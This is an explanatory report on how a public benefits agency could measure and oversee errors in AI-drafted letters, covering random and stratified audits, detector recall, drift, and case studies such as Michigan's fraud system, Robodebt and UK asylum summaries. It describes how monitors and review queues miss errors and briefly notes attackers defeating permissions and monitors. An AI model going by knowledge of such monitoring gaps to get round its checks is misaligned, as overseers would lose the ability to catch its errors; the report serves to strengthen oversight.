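Statisticians call this the **selective labels problem**, in which an earlier decision determines which cases have a known outcome. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) describes it in bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls the same problem at a company that made small loans. The company knew whether someone repaid only if a loan officer had approved the loan. It could therefore check an AI system's rejections of people who had received loans, but not its approvals of people the officers had refused.

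Retraining a detector only on reviewed alerts makes the problem worse. The 198 false alarms a day train it to flag fewer letters of that kind, while the 30 missed errors never enter the training data.

Insurers face the same difficulty when they investigate only the claims that look most fraudulent. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated claims with two characteristics that were equally important in predicting fraud. When the simulation always chose the most suspicious claim, it investigated the same kind of claim 1,000 times, with both characteristics at their highest. The model could learn the combined effect of the two characteristics from these claims but not the effect of each, so it settled on wrong values. When the simulation instead chose claims at random, with a higher chance for more suspicious ones, the model's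 estimates approached the true values. The researchers have not yet proved that this always works.

Tuning a detector on visible errors can also make it miss more. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) simulated a compliance check for lenders that began to flag too many cases after a rule change. Analysts reviewed every flagged case but only 5% of the rest, and software proposed adjustments. When the software accepted any adjustment that reduced the visible errors, in 49 of 90 runs the check ended up missing more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged. In one setting it missed 79.7% on average, yet its false-alarm rate looked ideal because it had mostly stopped flagging. When adjustments also had to pass a test on past cases with complete labels, the software accepted 144, and none increased errors on a separate set of past cases.

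Some organisations therefore keep a set of cases that no filter has screened. *Patching the Blind Spots* (2026) describes a payment fraud detector whose training data contain only transactions that earlier filters let through. Its operators keep a small unbiased group of transactions for evaluation. The benefits agency can use its random audit for the same purpose.

### Estimating recall from a random audit

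The agency audits 50 random letters a day. To estimate recall, it should draw all 50 from the unflagged letters, since auditors already read the flagged ones, and check cleared alerts through second reviews. In 20 working days, auditors read 1,000 unflagged letters and find about 3 errors. That 0.3% error rate implies about 29 missed errors a day and a recall of 71%.

Three errors are too few for a reliable estimate. The 95% confidence interval for 3 errors in 1,000 letters runs from 0.06% to 0.87%, or from roughly 6 to 85 missed errors a day. Recall could therefore be anywhere from 92% to 45%. A longer audit narrows the range slowly:

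| Length of audit | Letters read | Errors found | Missed errors a day | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 working days | 1,000 | 3 | 6–85 | 45–92% |
| 65 working days | 3,250 | 10 | 14–55 | 56–83% |
| 260 working days | 13,000 | 40 | 21–41 | 63–77% |

The last row requires a year in which neither the AI system nor the benefit rules change much.

Auditors also miss errors in the random audit. If they miss the same share there as among the alerts, both counts fall by the same proportion and the recall estimate doesn't change. But people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. If auditors catch 80% of the errors among alerts and only half of those in the random audit, they find 56 flagged errors a day and the equivalent of 15 unflagged ones. The agency would then estimate recall at 79% when it is 70%. As with the confidence scores, it can correct this by dividing each count by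 the auditors' catch rate for errors planted in the same queue.

A random audit must also use better evidence than the payment record, which can contain the same mistake as the letter. According to *Fraud and error in the benefit system, Financial Year Ending (FYE) 2025*, staff at the UK Department for Work & Pensions (DWP) estimated wrong payments by reviewing about 12,900 random claims, or 0.05% of the total for the benefits measured that year. They asked the claimants for evidence such as tenancy agreements and bank details. The department keeps these estimates separate from its fraud investigations.

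### Auditing risky letters more often

A random audit doesn't have to give every letter the same chance of selection. In **stratified sampling**, the agency divides the letters into groups and draws a random sample from each. It then estimates the total as:

missed errors = sum over groups of (letters in the group × errors found ÷ letters audited)

Suppose 1,732 of the unflagged letters have fairly high detector scores and contain 25 of the 30 missed errors, while the other 8,000 contain 5. A simple random audit of 1,000 letters estimates the number of missed errors per day with a standard error (how far an estimate typically falls from the truth) of about 17. Dividing the audit between the two groups in proportion to their size leaves the standard error at about 17. Dividing it equally, with 25 letters a day from each group, reduces the standard error to 13, which would otherwise take a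 simple random audit of about 1,760 letters.

If auditors find seven errors in the 500 riskier letters and none in the other 500, the estimate is 1,732 × 7 ÷ 500, or about 24 missed errors a day. An approximate 95% interval, based on how likely these results would be under each possible total, runs from 10 to 58, which puts recall between 55% and 88%. The same method gives an interval of 7 to 76 for the simple audit.

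The agency can also give each letter its own chance of selection. The **Horvitz–Thompson estimator** then weights every error by the inverse of that chance:

missed errors = Σ yᵢ ÷ πᵢ

The sum covers the audited letters, yᵢ is 1 if letter i is wrong and 0 if it is right, and πᵢ is the chance that the audit would select it. An error in a letter with a 5% chance of selection counts as 20 errors. Every letter needs some chance of selection, or the estimate will omit errors in letters that auditors could never see.

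Large weights make the estimate unstable. In the example above, one error found among the 8,000 low-scoring letters would add 16 missed errors a day to the estimate, while one found among the riskier letters would add 3.5. *Worth Weighting?* (2017) notes that the Horvitz–Thompson estimator is unbiased but highly variable. The Hájek version divides the weighted error count by the sum of the weights and multiplies by the number of letters. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) uses this version in its experiments, accepting a slight bias in return for less variation.

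In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) combined the two ideas by grouping predictions and then sampling the riskier-looking ones in each group more often. They compared the methods with simple random sampling. In this table, a value of 2 means that a method's average squared error was half that of random sampling, and a value below 1 means that its error was larger.

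| Data | Share of predictions wrong | Cases checked | Groups only | Risk weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Company data | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Company data | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

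The gains were largest where errors were rare, which is encouraging for the agency. But its detector has already removed the most suspicious letters, so the scores of the remaining letters are probably less useful for finding errors. When scores are poor, weighting by risk can do worse than random sampling, as it did for the breast cancer data.

An audit weighted by risk also corrects more errors, so the agency might want to use one sample for both correction and measurement. The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service, has kept the two apart. It selects about 15,000 tax returns a year at random for research and separately audits returns that look suspicious. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether one sample could do both jobs. They used research audits from 2006 to 2014 and had software choose 600 returns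 a year:

| How the software chose returns | Underpaid tax found | Average error in estimated underpayment | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Risk-weighted random choice | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Simple random choice | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |

Selecting the cases with the highest predictions gave stable estimates that were consistently wrong. Risk-weighted selection found almost as much tax and was right on average, but any one estimate could be far off. The benefits agency should therefore set its weights to measure accurately and rely on the alert queue to catch most errors.

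### Severe errors that are too rare to count

Suppose one of the 30 errors missed each day is Critical, such as a wrongful refusal of disability benefit. Auditors checking 50 random letters a day would find one about every 195 working days, or nine months. By then about 195 claimants would have received such a letter.

An audit that finds no errors in its sample doesn't show that there are none elsewhere. In that case, a common rule puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate at 3 divided by the sample size. For 1,000 letters the limit is 0.3%, so the agency could still be missing up to about 29 Critical errors a day.

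The agency can find more Critical errors when it knows which letters could contain them. If all the wrongful refusals were among 200 unflagged refusals a day, auditors who read 50 of those each day would find one about every four working days. A severe error in an unexpected place, such as a routine change of address that stops someone's payments, would still go uncounted. The agency should investigate every Critical error that turns up, even if it can't estimate how many there are.

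### Appeals, complaints and staff reports

Appeals and complaints can expose errors that no detector flagged, without auditors having to search for them. But people who don't know they were wronged don't appeal. Suppose 10 of the day's missed errors are obvious to the claimant, and 60% of those claimants complain. The other 20 are hard to notice, and only 5% of those claimants complain. Six of the agency's seven complaints (86%) would then be about obvious errors, even though these are only a third of the missed errors.

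Claimants who are ill, don't read the language well or fear losing other benefits may also not report an error they notice, and people who gain from an error have little reason to report it. Appeals can take months, by which time the agency may have replaced the model that wrote the letter. The number of appeals is therefore a poor measure of recall. A fall in appeals could mean that the agency has stopped explaining in its letters how to appeal.

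The UK's Department for Work and Pensions estimates underpayments from a sample of claims rather than relying on claimants to report them. Its *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) estimates that the department's mistakes led it to underpay claimants by £1.2 billion in the 2025–26 financial year, or 0.4% of benefit spending.

Complaints are more useful for finding the cause of an error, because the agency can trace the faulty letter in its log.

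Staff reports have similar gaps, even where staff are trained to notice harm. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), took cases of patient harm identified in the office's earlier study and looked for them in the hospitals' reporting systems. Half were missing, often because staff used a narrow definition of harm or didn't normally record such events. TechTarget puts the missing share at 49% for October 2018, down from 86% in the inspector general's 2012 report. A related memorandum, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, found that hospitals had passed on only 5 of the 15 recorded events that rules required them to report. An agency that asks staff to report "serious AI errors" should define the term with examples, or staff may leave out an error because they corrected it in time.

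With seeded test cases, the agency knows where the errors are, so it can count the ones the detector misses. It copies letters, inserts known errors and runs the copies through the detector. Unlike the planted errors that test auditors, these need no auditor time, so the agency can run thousands. The results give recall for each type of error, but overall recall on real letters also depends on how common each type is. If the detector catches 95% of missing zeros and 20% of outdated income limits, overall recall would be 72.5% when 70% of errors are missing zeros and 30% are outdated limits, and 42.5% when those shares are reversed. The agency still needs the random audit to estimate the real mix and to find errors that nobody thought to seed.

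### Testing a new queue before adopting it

Once the agency learns what its detector misses, it may want to rank letters differently. With a fixed number of reviews, each letter added to the queue displaces another. PairAudit, the paired test by Tao and Jiang described earlier, uses auditors' latest decisions to test whether the swap is worthwhile.

The method can replace up to a third of the queue with new cases. Each pair that auditors review scores +1 if only the new case is an error, −1 if only the old one is, and 0 if both or neither are. The method abandons the exchange if the chance that the exchange will find more errors falls below 5%. Every case that auditors read during the test counts towards the review budget.

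The researchers tested this on four collections of network traffic. They left one type of attack out of each detector's training, then allowed 10% of the cases to be reviewed. The table shows how many errors were corrected with each of three ways of choosing those cases. Trust Score is an existing method that prioritises cases resembling known examples of a different class.

| Withheld attack | Cases reviewed | Least confident first | PairAudit | Trust Score |
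|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzers | 2,531 | 225 | 328 | 201 |
| Hulk | 2,712 | 1,098 | 1,887 | 1,984 |
| RDOS | 1,419 | 440 | 781 | 399 |
| XSS | 1,141 | 383 | 463 | 550 |

PairAudit beat the existing queue in all four tests, while Trust Score beat it in two and did worse in two. In another test, on data about academic co-authors, the proposed exchange was harmful. PairAudit rejected it after 66 reviews and corrected 1,097 errors. The unchanged queue corrected 1,120, and making the exchange without a test would have corrected only 863.

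These results may overstate how well the method works, since the researchers selected the tasks retrospectively and assumed that reviewers never make mistakes. They also gave every error the same value. A benefits agency would have to score pairs by severity, so that one wrongful refusal could outweigh several misspelt names. It would probably need more pairs too, because most of its letters are correct and a pair of correct letters doesn't favour either queue. PairAudit can't replace the random audit, because it checks only the cases that one of the two rankings selects.

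### Noticing drift and resetting thresholds

**Drift** is a change over time in the outputs, in the rules that make them right or wrong, or in how well a detector works. It can result from a model update, a new benefit rule or a gradual change in who claims benefits. The random audit detects drift slowly. Suppose the agency raises an alarm when it finds seven or more errors in 1,000 unflagged letters. If missed errors stayed at 30 a day, chance alone would trigger the alarm in about 4% of four-week periods. If they doubled to 60 a day, the alarm would go off in only about 42% of periods.

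When the agency knows what has changed, it can focus its audits on the letters affected by the change. Suppose a new income limit takes effect, and the AI system wrongly applies the old one in 30 of the 500 unflagged letters a day that depend on it. If auditors read 50 of those 500 letters, they have a 96% chance of finding at least one of these errors on the first day. If they spread the 50 audits across all unflagged letters, the chance is about 14%. After a week or two, the agency can go back to its usual sample.

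The provider of a commercial model may update it without notice while the agency's own software stays the same. Akhtyamov suggests regularly running a fixed set of prompts to detect such changes. The agency could have the AI system draft letters for the same 200 invented claimants every night and investigate when payments, dates or decisions differ from the previous night's.

Averages can reveal gradual drift. *SHERLOCK* (2025), a system for managing risk in online shopping, tracks a seven-day average of its main performance measure and retrains when the average falls 5% below its stable level. The benefits agency could track its detector's precision this way, but precision measures only flagged letters. Totals can also hide changes between groups. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) gives a fraud example in which drift caused more payments to be wrongly declined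 for some groups of customers and fewer for others, while the overall decline rate and fraud losses barely changed. The agency should therefore compare results by type of benefit and letter.

Before it resets a threshold, the agency needs to know what has drifted. Three measures together can suggest the cause:

| Alerts | Share upheld by auditors | Errors in the random audit | Likely cause | Response |
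|---|---|---|---|---|
| More | Higher | More | The AI system makes more errors | Lower the threshold if auditors have time, or pause the system |
| More | Lower | About the same | The detector misreads correct letters | Repair the detector |
| About the same | About the same | More | The detector can't recognise a new kind of error | Add a check for that error |
| Fewer | Lower | Fewer | The AI system has improved | Recalibrate, then consider a lower threshold |

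A new threshold would help little in the second and third cases. If a changed date format makes a rule flag every letter, raising the threshold to stop those flags would also hide real errors. Lowering it won't help with an error that receives the same score as a correct letter.

After a policy change, the agency must also update its test letters, because a letter that was right under last year's income limit may be wrong under this year's. In Akhtyamov's simulation, the software tested adjustments against the old labels and rejected all of them, including the correct ones. Relabeling each past case by applying the new rule to its stored facts fixed this. The agency can do the same with the inputs in its log, but someone should check the new rule first, because a mistake in it would mislabel every affected letter.

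The agency should reset thresholds after any model update, rule change or detector repair that alters these results, and otherwise on a regular schedule. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) warns that fixed thresholds get worse without anyone noticing and recommends a recalibration schedule that supervisors can audit. A rise from three errors to five in the monthly random audit isn't a good reason to reset them, since chance often produces a difference that large.

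The agency should test each new threshold on seeded errors and random audit letters as well as reviewed alerts, then compare the expected number of alerts with its review capacity. It can run the old and new thresholds side by side for a few days and have auditors read a sample of the letters that only one flags. It should log the old setting so staff can restore it if the new one misses more errors.

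## Automated flagging compared with manual review in public agencies

With a detector and ten auditors who catch 80% of the errors in the letters they review, the benefits agency still sends 44 wrong letters a day. Whether that is good or bad depends on the alternative, which could be having people read every letter, having them read only a random sample, or letting the software act with no human review.

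### Four arrangements for the same 10,000 letters

The following figures assume that auditors catch 80% of errors, wrongly change 1% of the correct letters they read, and cost $10 per letter. The figures exclude the cost of running the detector.

| Arrangement | Letters read a day | Auditors needed | Review cost a day | Errors stopped (of 100) | Sound letters wrongly changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
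| Review of every letter | 10,000 | 250 | $100,000 | 80 | 99 |
| Random audit only | 400 | 10 | $4,000 | 3 | 4 |
| Flagging with human review | 268 | 7 | $2,680 | 56 | 2 |
| No human review | 0 | 0 | $0 | 0 | 0 |

Reading every letter stops only 24 more errors than flagging does, at about $4,000 for each extra error. The auditors would also spoil 99 sound letters, more than the number of errors they stop. The estimate that full review stops 80 errors is itself optimistic, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. If auditors caught only half of the errors among unsorted letters, full review would stop 50 a day, fewer than flagging stops with a fraction of the reading.

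A random audit costs about $1,250 per error stopped, the same as full review, because in both cases auditors open letters without knowing which are likely to contain errors. The reason to run a random audit is to measure the error rate.

The arrangements also differ in speed. Full review delays every letter, and the agency's current team of ten would need 25 working days to read what the AI system drafts in one day. Flagging delays at most 268 letters. A random audit delays none if auditors read the letters after they are posted.

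Software is more consistent than people because it gives two claimants with the same facts the same result. But a wrong rule in software produces the same mistake in every case it covers, whereas mistakes vary among auditors who interpret a vague rule differently.

Accountability is clearest under full review, because the log lists an auditor for every letter. Relying on one reviewer can still be a weak safeguard, as it was at the VA, where the clinician was the only check on each AI-written note. With flagging, no auditor has approved the 9,732 unflagged letters, so the agency has to name someone who is responsible for the detector and its threshold.

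The main difference for the claimant is who has to find the mistake. Under full review, auditors can correct a letter before it goes out, and under flagging they can do so if the detector catches the error. Under the other two arrangements, correction depends almost entirely on the claimant noticing the error and appealing.

Without human review, the agency could either post every letter unchecked or act on the detector's flags automatically, for instance by cancelling every flagged letter. Automatic cancellation would stop 70 wrong letters but also cancel 198 sound ones, with nobody to restore them. Michigan and Australia both built benefit systems in which a software flag could become a decision without human review.

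### Michigan's fraud findings, with and without staff

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system to identify fraud and impose penalties. The software decided some cases alone and passed others to staff. The agency later reviewed the cases that nobody had appealed, and Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

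| Who handled the original case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software first, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

An earlier stage of the review, covered in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), had a higher reversal rate of 93%. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* reports 20,965 reversals in 22,427 cases at that stage. The 85% figure covers more cases and is the better one for decisions the software made alone.

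According to the agency's final statement, the 44% covers cases that the software started and then referred to an investigator "for further review or action". An earlier statement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), mentions only "some level of staff involvement". Neither description establishes that an investigator spoke to the claimant or reached an independent conclusion, so the 44% can't be read as the error rate of human reviewers. The software may also have referred different kinds of cases to staff than it handled alone, so the gap between 85% and 44% doesn't measure how much the staff helped.

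By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases that had involved staff and reversed 47.5% of them. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a quarter and used the average as evidence of work in weeks when the claimant reported none. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice. An investigator who followed the agency's method would have confirmed the software's finding, however carefully they read the file. Another 15% of the reversals came after staff contacted the claimant and got new information, which an investigator might in some cases have obtained the first time.

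A reversal didn't always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. According to the agency, most of these claimants had received benefits they weren't due but hadn't intended fraud. Reviewers also reversed the wage-averaging cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often didn't, so some of these findings were unproven but may have been correct. Either way, the agency had punished people for fraud it couldn't prove, and it began refunding more than $20.8 million.

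Few of those people had appealed. Appeals settled 4,955 of roughly 67,700 fraud cases from the period, or about 7%. When the agency reviewed the rest, it reversed about 70%, so the low number of appeals was not a sign of accuracy.

One possible explanation is that many people didn't know there was anything to answer. Associated Press (2017) describes a class-action lawsuit alleging that the software sent questions to claimants' online accounts and ruled against people who never saw them. In January 2017 a federal judge ordered the state to stop collecting money on fraud findings from the period until staff had reviewed and affirmed each case. In August 2015 the agency had stopped letting software decide fraud cases alone, but it took another two years to finish reviewing the old ones.

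### Robodebt and the removal of human checks

Before Robodebt, Australia had something close to alert triage. The Department of Human Services compared the income that benefit recipients declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the highest likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if the discrepancy remained, required the employer to provide details.

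The government replaced this with an automated scheme that began with pilots in 2015 and went fully online in September 2016. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, investigated the scheme, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces a long part of its final report. The department aimed to reduce human involvement, preferably to zero. The software prompted recipients to explain a discrepancy online. If they didn't, it spread the employer's figure evenly over the period of employment and raised a debt wherever the average was too high for the benefit paid.

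Suppose someone earned 13,000 Australian dollars in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half. The software would average that income over the year's 26 fortnights, assigning 500 dollars to each, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing. It would then treat the benefits paid in those 13 fortnights as too high. By law, entitlement depended on actual income in each fortnight, and government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply.

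As the checks disappeared, the number of cases rose from 20,000 staff reviews a year to 20,000 online notices a week. The Commission thought the earlier reviews had probably already found most of the overpaid money, since staff had picked the most promising files. The department was therefore pursuing weaker cases while removing the people who could tell which ones were mistaken. The benefits agency would be doing the same if it loosened its detector's threshold and removed its auditors.

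The scheme left recipients to find the errors and made it hard for them to do so. In the pilots, only about 40% of them made contact. Staff deliberately left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters to push people online. Some recipients logged on and correctly confirmed their annual earnings, but the software still averaged those earnings and raised a debt. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those subject to the online system, had debts based on averaging.

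AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in how this phase of the scheme calculated and notified debts. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Commission's conclusion that removing the human element was a key factor in the harm.

Restoring the staff wouldn't have been enough, though, because the fault lay in the rule, as in Michigan, and people following it could make the same errors as software. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of the scheme, and staff still relied on the tax office figures to raise a debt when a recipient didn't respond.

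Someone outside the agency may notice such a fault more easily. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies using automated decisions give people a clear path to review, explain the process in plain language, and make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also asked the government to consider giving a public body the power to monitor and audit such decisions.

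The cases show how little a second check adds when the reviewer uses the same faulty rule, and how many wrong decisions can stand because nobody appeals. But both systems flagged people, and their errors came mostly from a fixed calculation, so they can't be used to estimate how often an AI-written letter is wrong or what share of errors an auditor reading such letters would catch. Investigators judge whether a claimant lied, which is a different task from comparing a letter with a file. An 85% reversal rate for fraud findings is also no basis for predicting how many of a detector's flags on letters would be false.

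### Asylum summaries, from full review to a small sample

The British interior ministry's asylum summaries are a closer test, because a language model writes them and staff check them. Specialists checked every summary in the pilot and removed 9%, but checked only about 0.3% after the tool entered general use in April 2026.

In the pilot, the Home Office found that decision-makers with summaries took 23 minutes (32%) less to review interview transcripts than a comparison group. In a sample of decisions from both groups, a similar share passed the Home Office's checks, and none of the reasons given for a failure concerned the tool. But the specialists had already removed the bad summaries, so the pilot tested decisions made with screened summaries. Decision-makers now use mostly unscreened ones.

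The figures also explain why an agency might give up full review. If 23 minutes is a 32% saving, reviewing a transcript without a summary takes about 72 minutes. A specialist who read the transcript at that speed to check the summary would take about three times as long as the tool saves, and any check of 23 minutes or more would cancel the saving.

Members of Parliament asked the ministry two questions about accuracy in the weeks before the tool entered general use. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament on 20 April, the minister, Norris (2026), gave only the pilot's error figures. Eight days later, asked how the ministry would keep inaccurate summaries from caseworkers, Norris said that decision-makers must read all the evidence and that staff regularly check the quality of interviews and decisions. He added that the ministry was setting up expert testing and a feedback route like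 those for its policy search tool. None of these measures stops a faulty summary before a caseworker reads it.

The later results are limited. Illingworth reports that 139 of the 203 summaries checked passed and 45 (22%) failed, which leaves 19 unexplained. If the ministry chose the 203 at random, the true failure rate is probably between 17% and 28%. A summary fails if the experts find it unhelpful for getting to know the case or score its factual consistency at 2 or below. They also score whether it leaves out the most important facts, but a bad score on this measure can't make it fail. The 22% may therefore include accurate but unhelpful summaries and exclude some with serious omissions.

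The experts don't seem to agree closely on what counts as a failure. Summaries that fail, or that someone flags, go to a second review. Of the 56 summaries that went to a second review, 30 failed again.

Caseworkers sent only seven reports to the feedback inbox in four months, during which Illingworth estimates that the tool may have written about 70,000 summaries. If 22% of those would have failed the experts' check, that is about 15,000 summaries. Even if only a few hundred contained a factual error that mattered, caseworkers would have reported very few of them.

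The ministry says in its defence that caseworkers make the decisions. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) quotes the ministry as saying that staff can't use the tools in isolation, that it monitors the tools' performance, and that it will publish updated evaluations. If caseworkers do read every transcript in full, they are also checking the summaries, and the real coverage is far higher than 0.3%.

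Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes came from time spent on the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the record. That doesn't quite follow, since someone who already knows the outline of a case can read the record faster without skipping any of it. The pilot measured only how long people took, so it can't show whether they skipped parts of the record. The ministry could test this by planting errors in copies of old summaries and counting how many caseworkers notice.

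Claimants may correct the record of their interview, but they don't see the AI summary, and the ministry doesn't specifically tell them that it used AI. The people most likely to notice a fact missing from the summary therefore have no chance to point it out. Open Rights Group wants the ministry to suspend both tools and commission an independent audit. The borders inspector found last year that one tool's effectiveness and reliability varied, and has asked the group for more information while choosing next year's inspections.

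Flagging would give the ministry an option between checking every summary and checking three in a thousand. An AI judge could list the main facts in each transcript and look for them in the summary, and specialists could then read the summaries with the most serious omissions. They would still need to read a random sample to find out what the judge missed.

### Two US officials on the human in the loop

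*Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that two US officials took opposite positions on whether agencies can afford human review at a conference in Washington in October 2026.

Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because the government no longer has the staff or contractors for it. He would let AI tools do the work and report back to people. His conditions included minimal privileges for the tools, a strong risk management framework, analysis and separation of the agency's networks, and continuous monitoring.

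The benefits agency's figures support him on staffing. Its ten auditors have 4,800 minutes a day between them, so approving all 10,000 letters would leave 29 seconds for each. Every letter would have a person's name on it but get little checking, which is the false reassurance that Green warns about. Limits on what a tool can do don't depend on anyone's attention. For example, software that has no permission to change a payment can't change one wrongly.

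Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, defended keeping people involved. He called AI a real threat to security and warned that defences once considered extremely secure could become meaningless. He also compared using AI to giving a gun to a child, because whoever hands it over remains responsible for the consequences.

His security point weakens the case for relying on technical limits. Permissions, network barriers and monitors are all software, and an attacker who defeats one may defeat the others. A person who has to approve a serious action, using information from outside the affected system, is a separate barrier. His point about responsibility holds even without an attacker. An agency that must answer for wrongful refusals has good reason to have someone with authority read a refusal before issuing it.

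Permissions can prevent much of the harm from AI tools on government networks. They do less for a system that writes letters, because it can do harm with only the permission to send them. Limiting the system to drafts would help only if someone read the drafts. But no agency could have a person approve every routine action that software takes on a network. How much human review an agency needs therefore depends partly on how much harm it can rule out by restricting the system.

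Rojas's proposal also needs more people than the word "untenable" suggests, since someone has to read the tools' reports and respond to what the monitors find. Federal rules already require human oversight of high-impact AI in proportion to the risk, so agencies must provide it for those uses even when they are short of staff.

### The question NIST left open

The same problem came up at the workshops that Rao and colleagues held in April and May 2025. One brought together 33 people from federal agencies and another 26 outside experts, and a larger one had 157 attendees from companies, universities and other organisations. Participants mentioned the extra cost of requiring a human in the loop and asked how people who label outputs should work alongside AI judges as systems grow.

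The resulting NIST publication, AI 800-4 (March 2026), lists how to "balance and integrate" automated and human-validated monitoring among its open questions and doesn't try to answer it. The organisers took notes but made no recordings, and they chose many participants for their expertise. The publication is therefore a good guide to the problems practitioners face, but not to how common each one is.

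Participants also said they lacked reliable correct answers against which to measure an AI system, which suggests that the right balance depends on more than the ratio of software to staff. Auditors' decisions can supply these answers, so an agency that cuts human review too far also loses its means of testing the detectors that replaced it.

The other concern was what happens after detection. The complaint that nobody knew the plan for an anomaly came with the question, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" An agency that can't answer this won't gain much from a better detector. Naming a person who can withdraw a letter, and setting a deadline for doing so, would help more than adding another check.

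### When each arrangement is defensible

Reviewing every output makes sense when outputs are few or errors are very harmful. If 1% of letters are wrong, auditors catch 80% of the errors and each review costs $10, review pays for itself when the average error does more than $1,250 of harm, not counting errors that auditors introduce into correct letters. Full review also suits a pilot, when the agency doesn't yet know its error rate. Reviewers need evidence that the AI system didn't supply and enough time for each output; 29 seconds is too short to count as review.

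A random audit alone is defensible if errors are mild, easy for the person affected to notice and simple to correct. Appointment reminders might qualify. The agency should decide in advance what error rate would make it pause the system, and read enough outputs to detect that rate. Asylum summaries have high stakes and claimants never see them, so they don't qualify unless the ministry can show that caseworkers catch the mistakes by reading the transcripts.

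**Flagging with human review** suits large volumes of outputs in which some errors are serious. The agency has to measure the detector's recall with a random audit, keep the number of alerts within its review capacity, and give auditors the power to withdraw an output. It also needs someone other than the auditors to check the rules that auditors and the detector apply. Otherwise, it could repeat Michigan's mistake even if a person reviews every case.

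Automated action without review is defensible only when the rule is lawful and exact, the data are current, and any mistake is easy to reverse. The person affected must also know about the decision, be able to reach someone who can change it, and not lose money while disputing it. An agency might let software pay arrears when two reliable records show that it owes them, but it shouldn't let software impose a debt or a fraud penalty because someone failed to reply.

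An agency can use different review methods for different letters. The benefits agency might audit a random sample of appointment reminders, flag doubtful payment letters, and have auditors read every refusal of benefit. If 200 unflagged refusals a day contain one that is wrong, reading them all would cost $2,000 a day. Auditors who caught 80% of the errors would stop about four wrongful refusals in a five-day week, at $2,500 each. If they caught only half, the cost would rise to $4,000 each, which is still worthwhile if a wrongful refusal costs a claimant $5,000. The extra reading would raise the daily workload to 518 reviews, and the agency would need five more auditors to keep the team below 90% of capacity.
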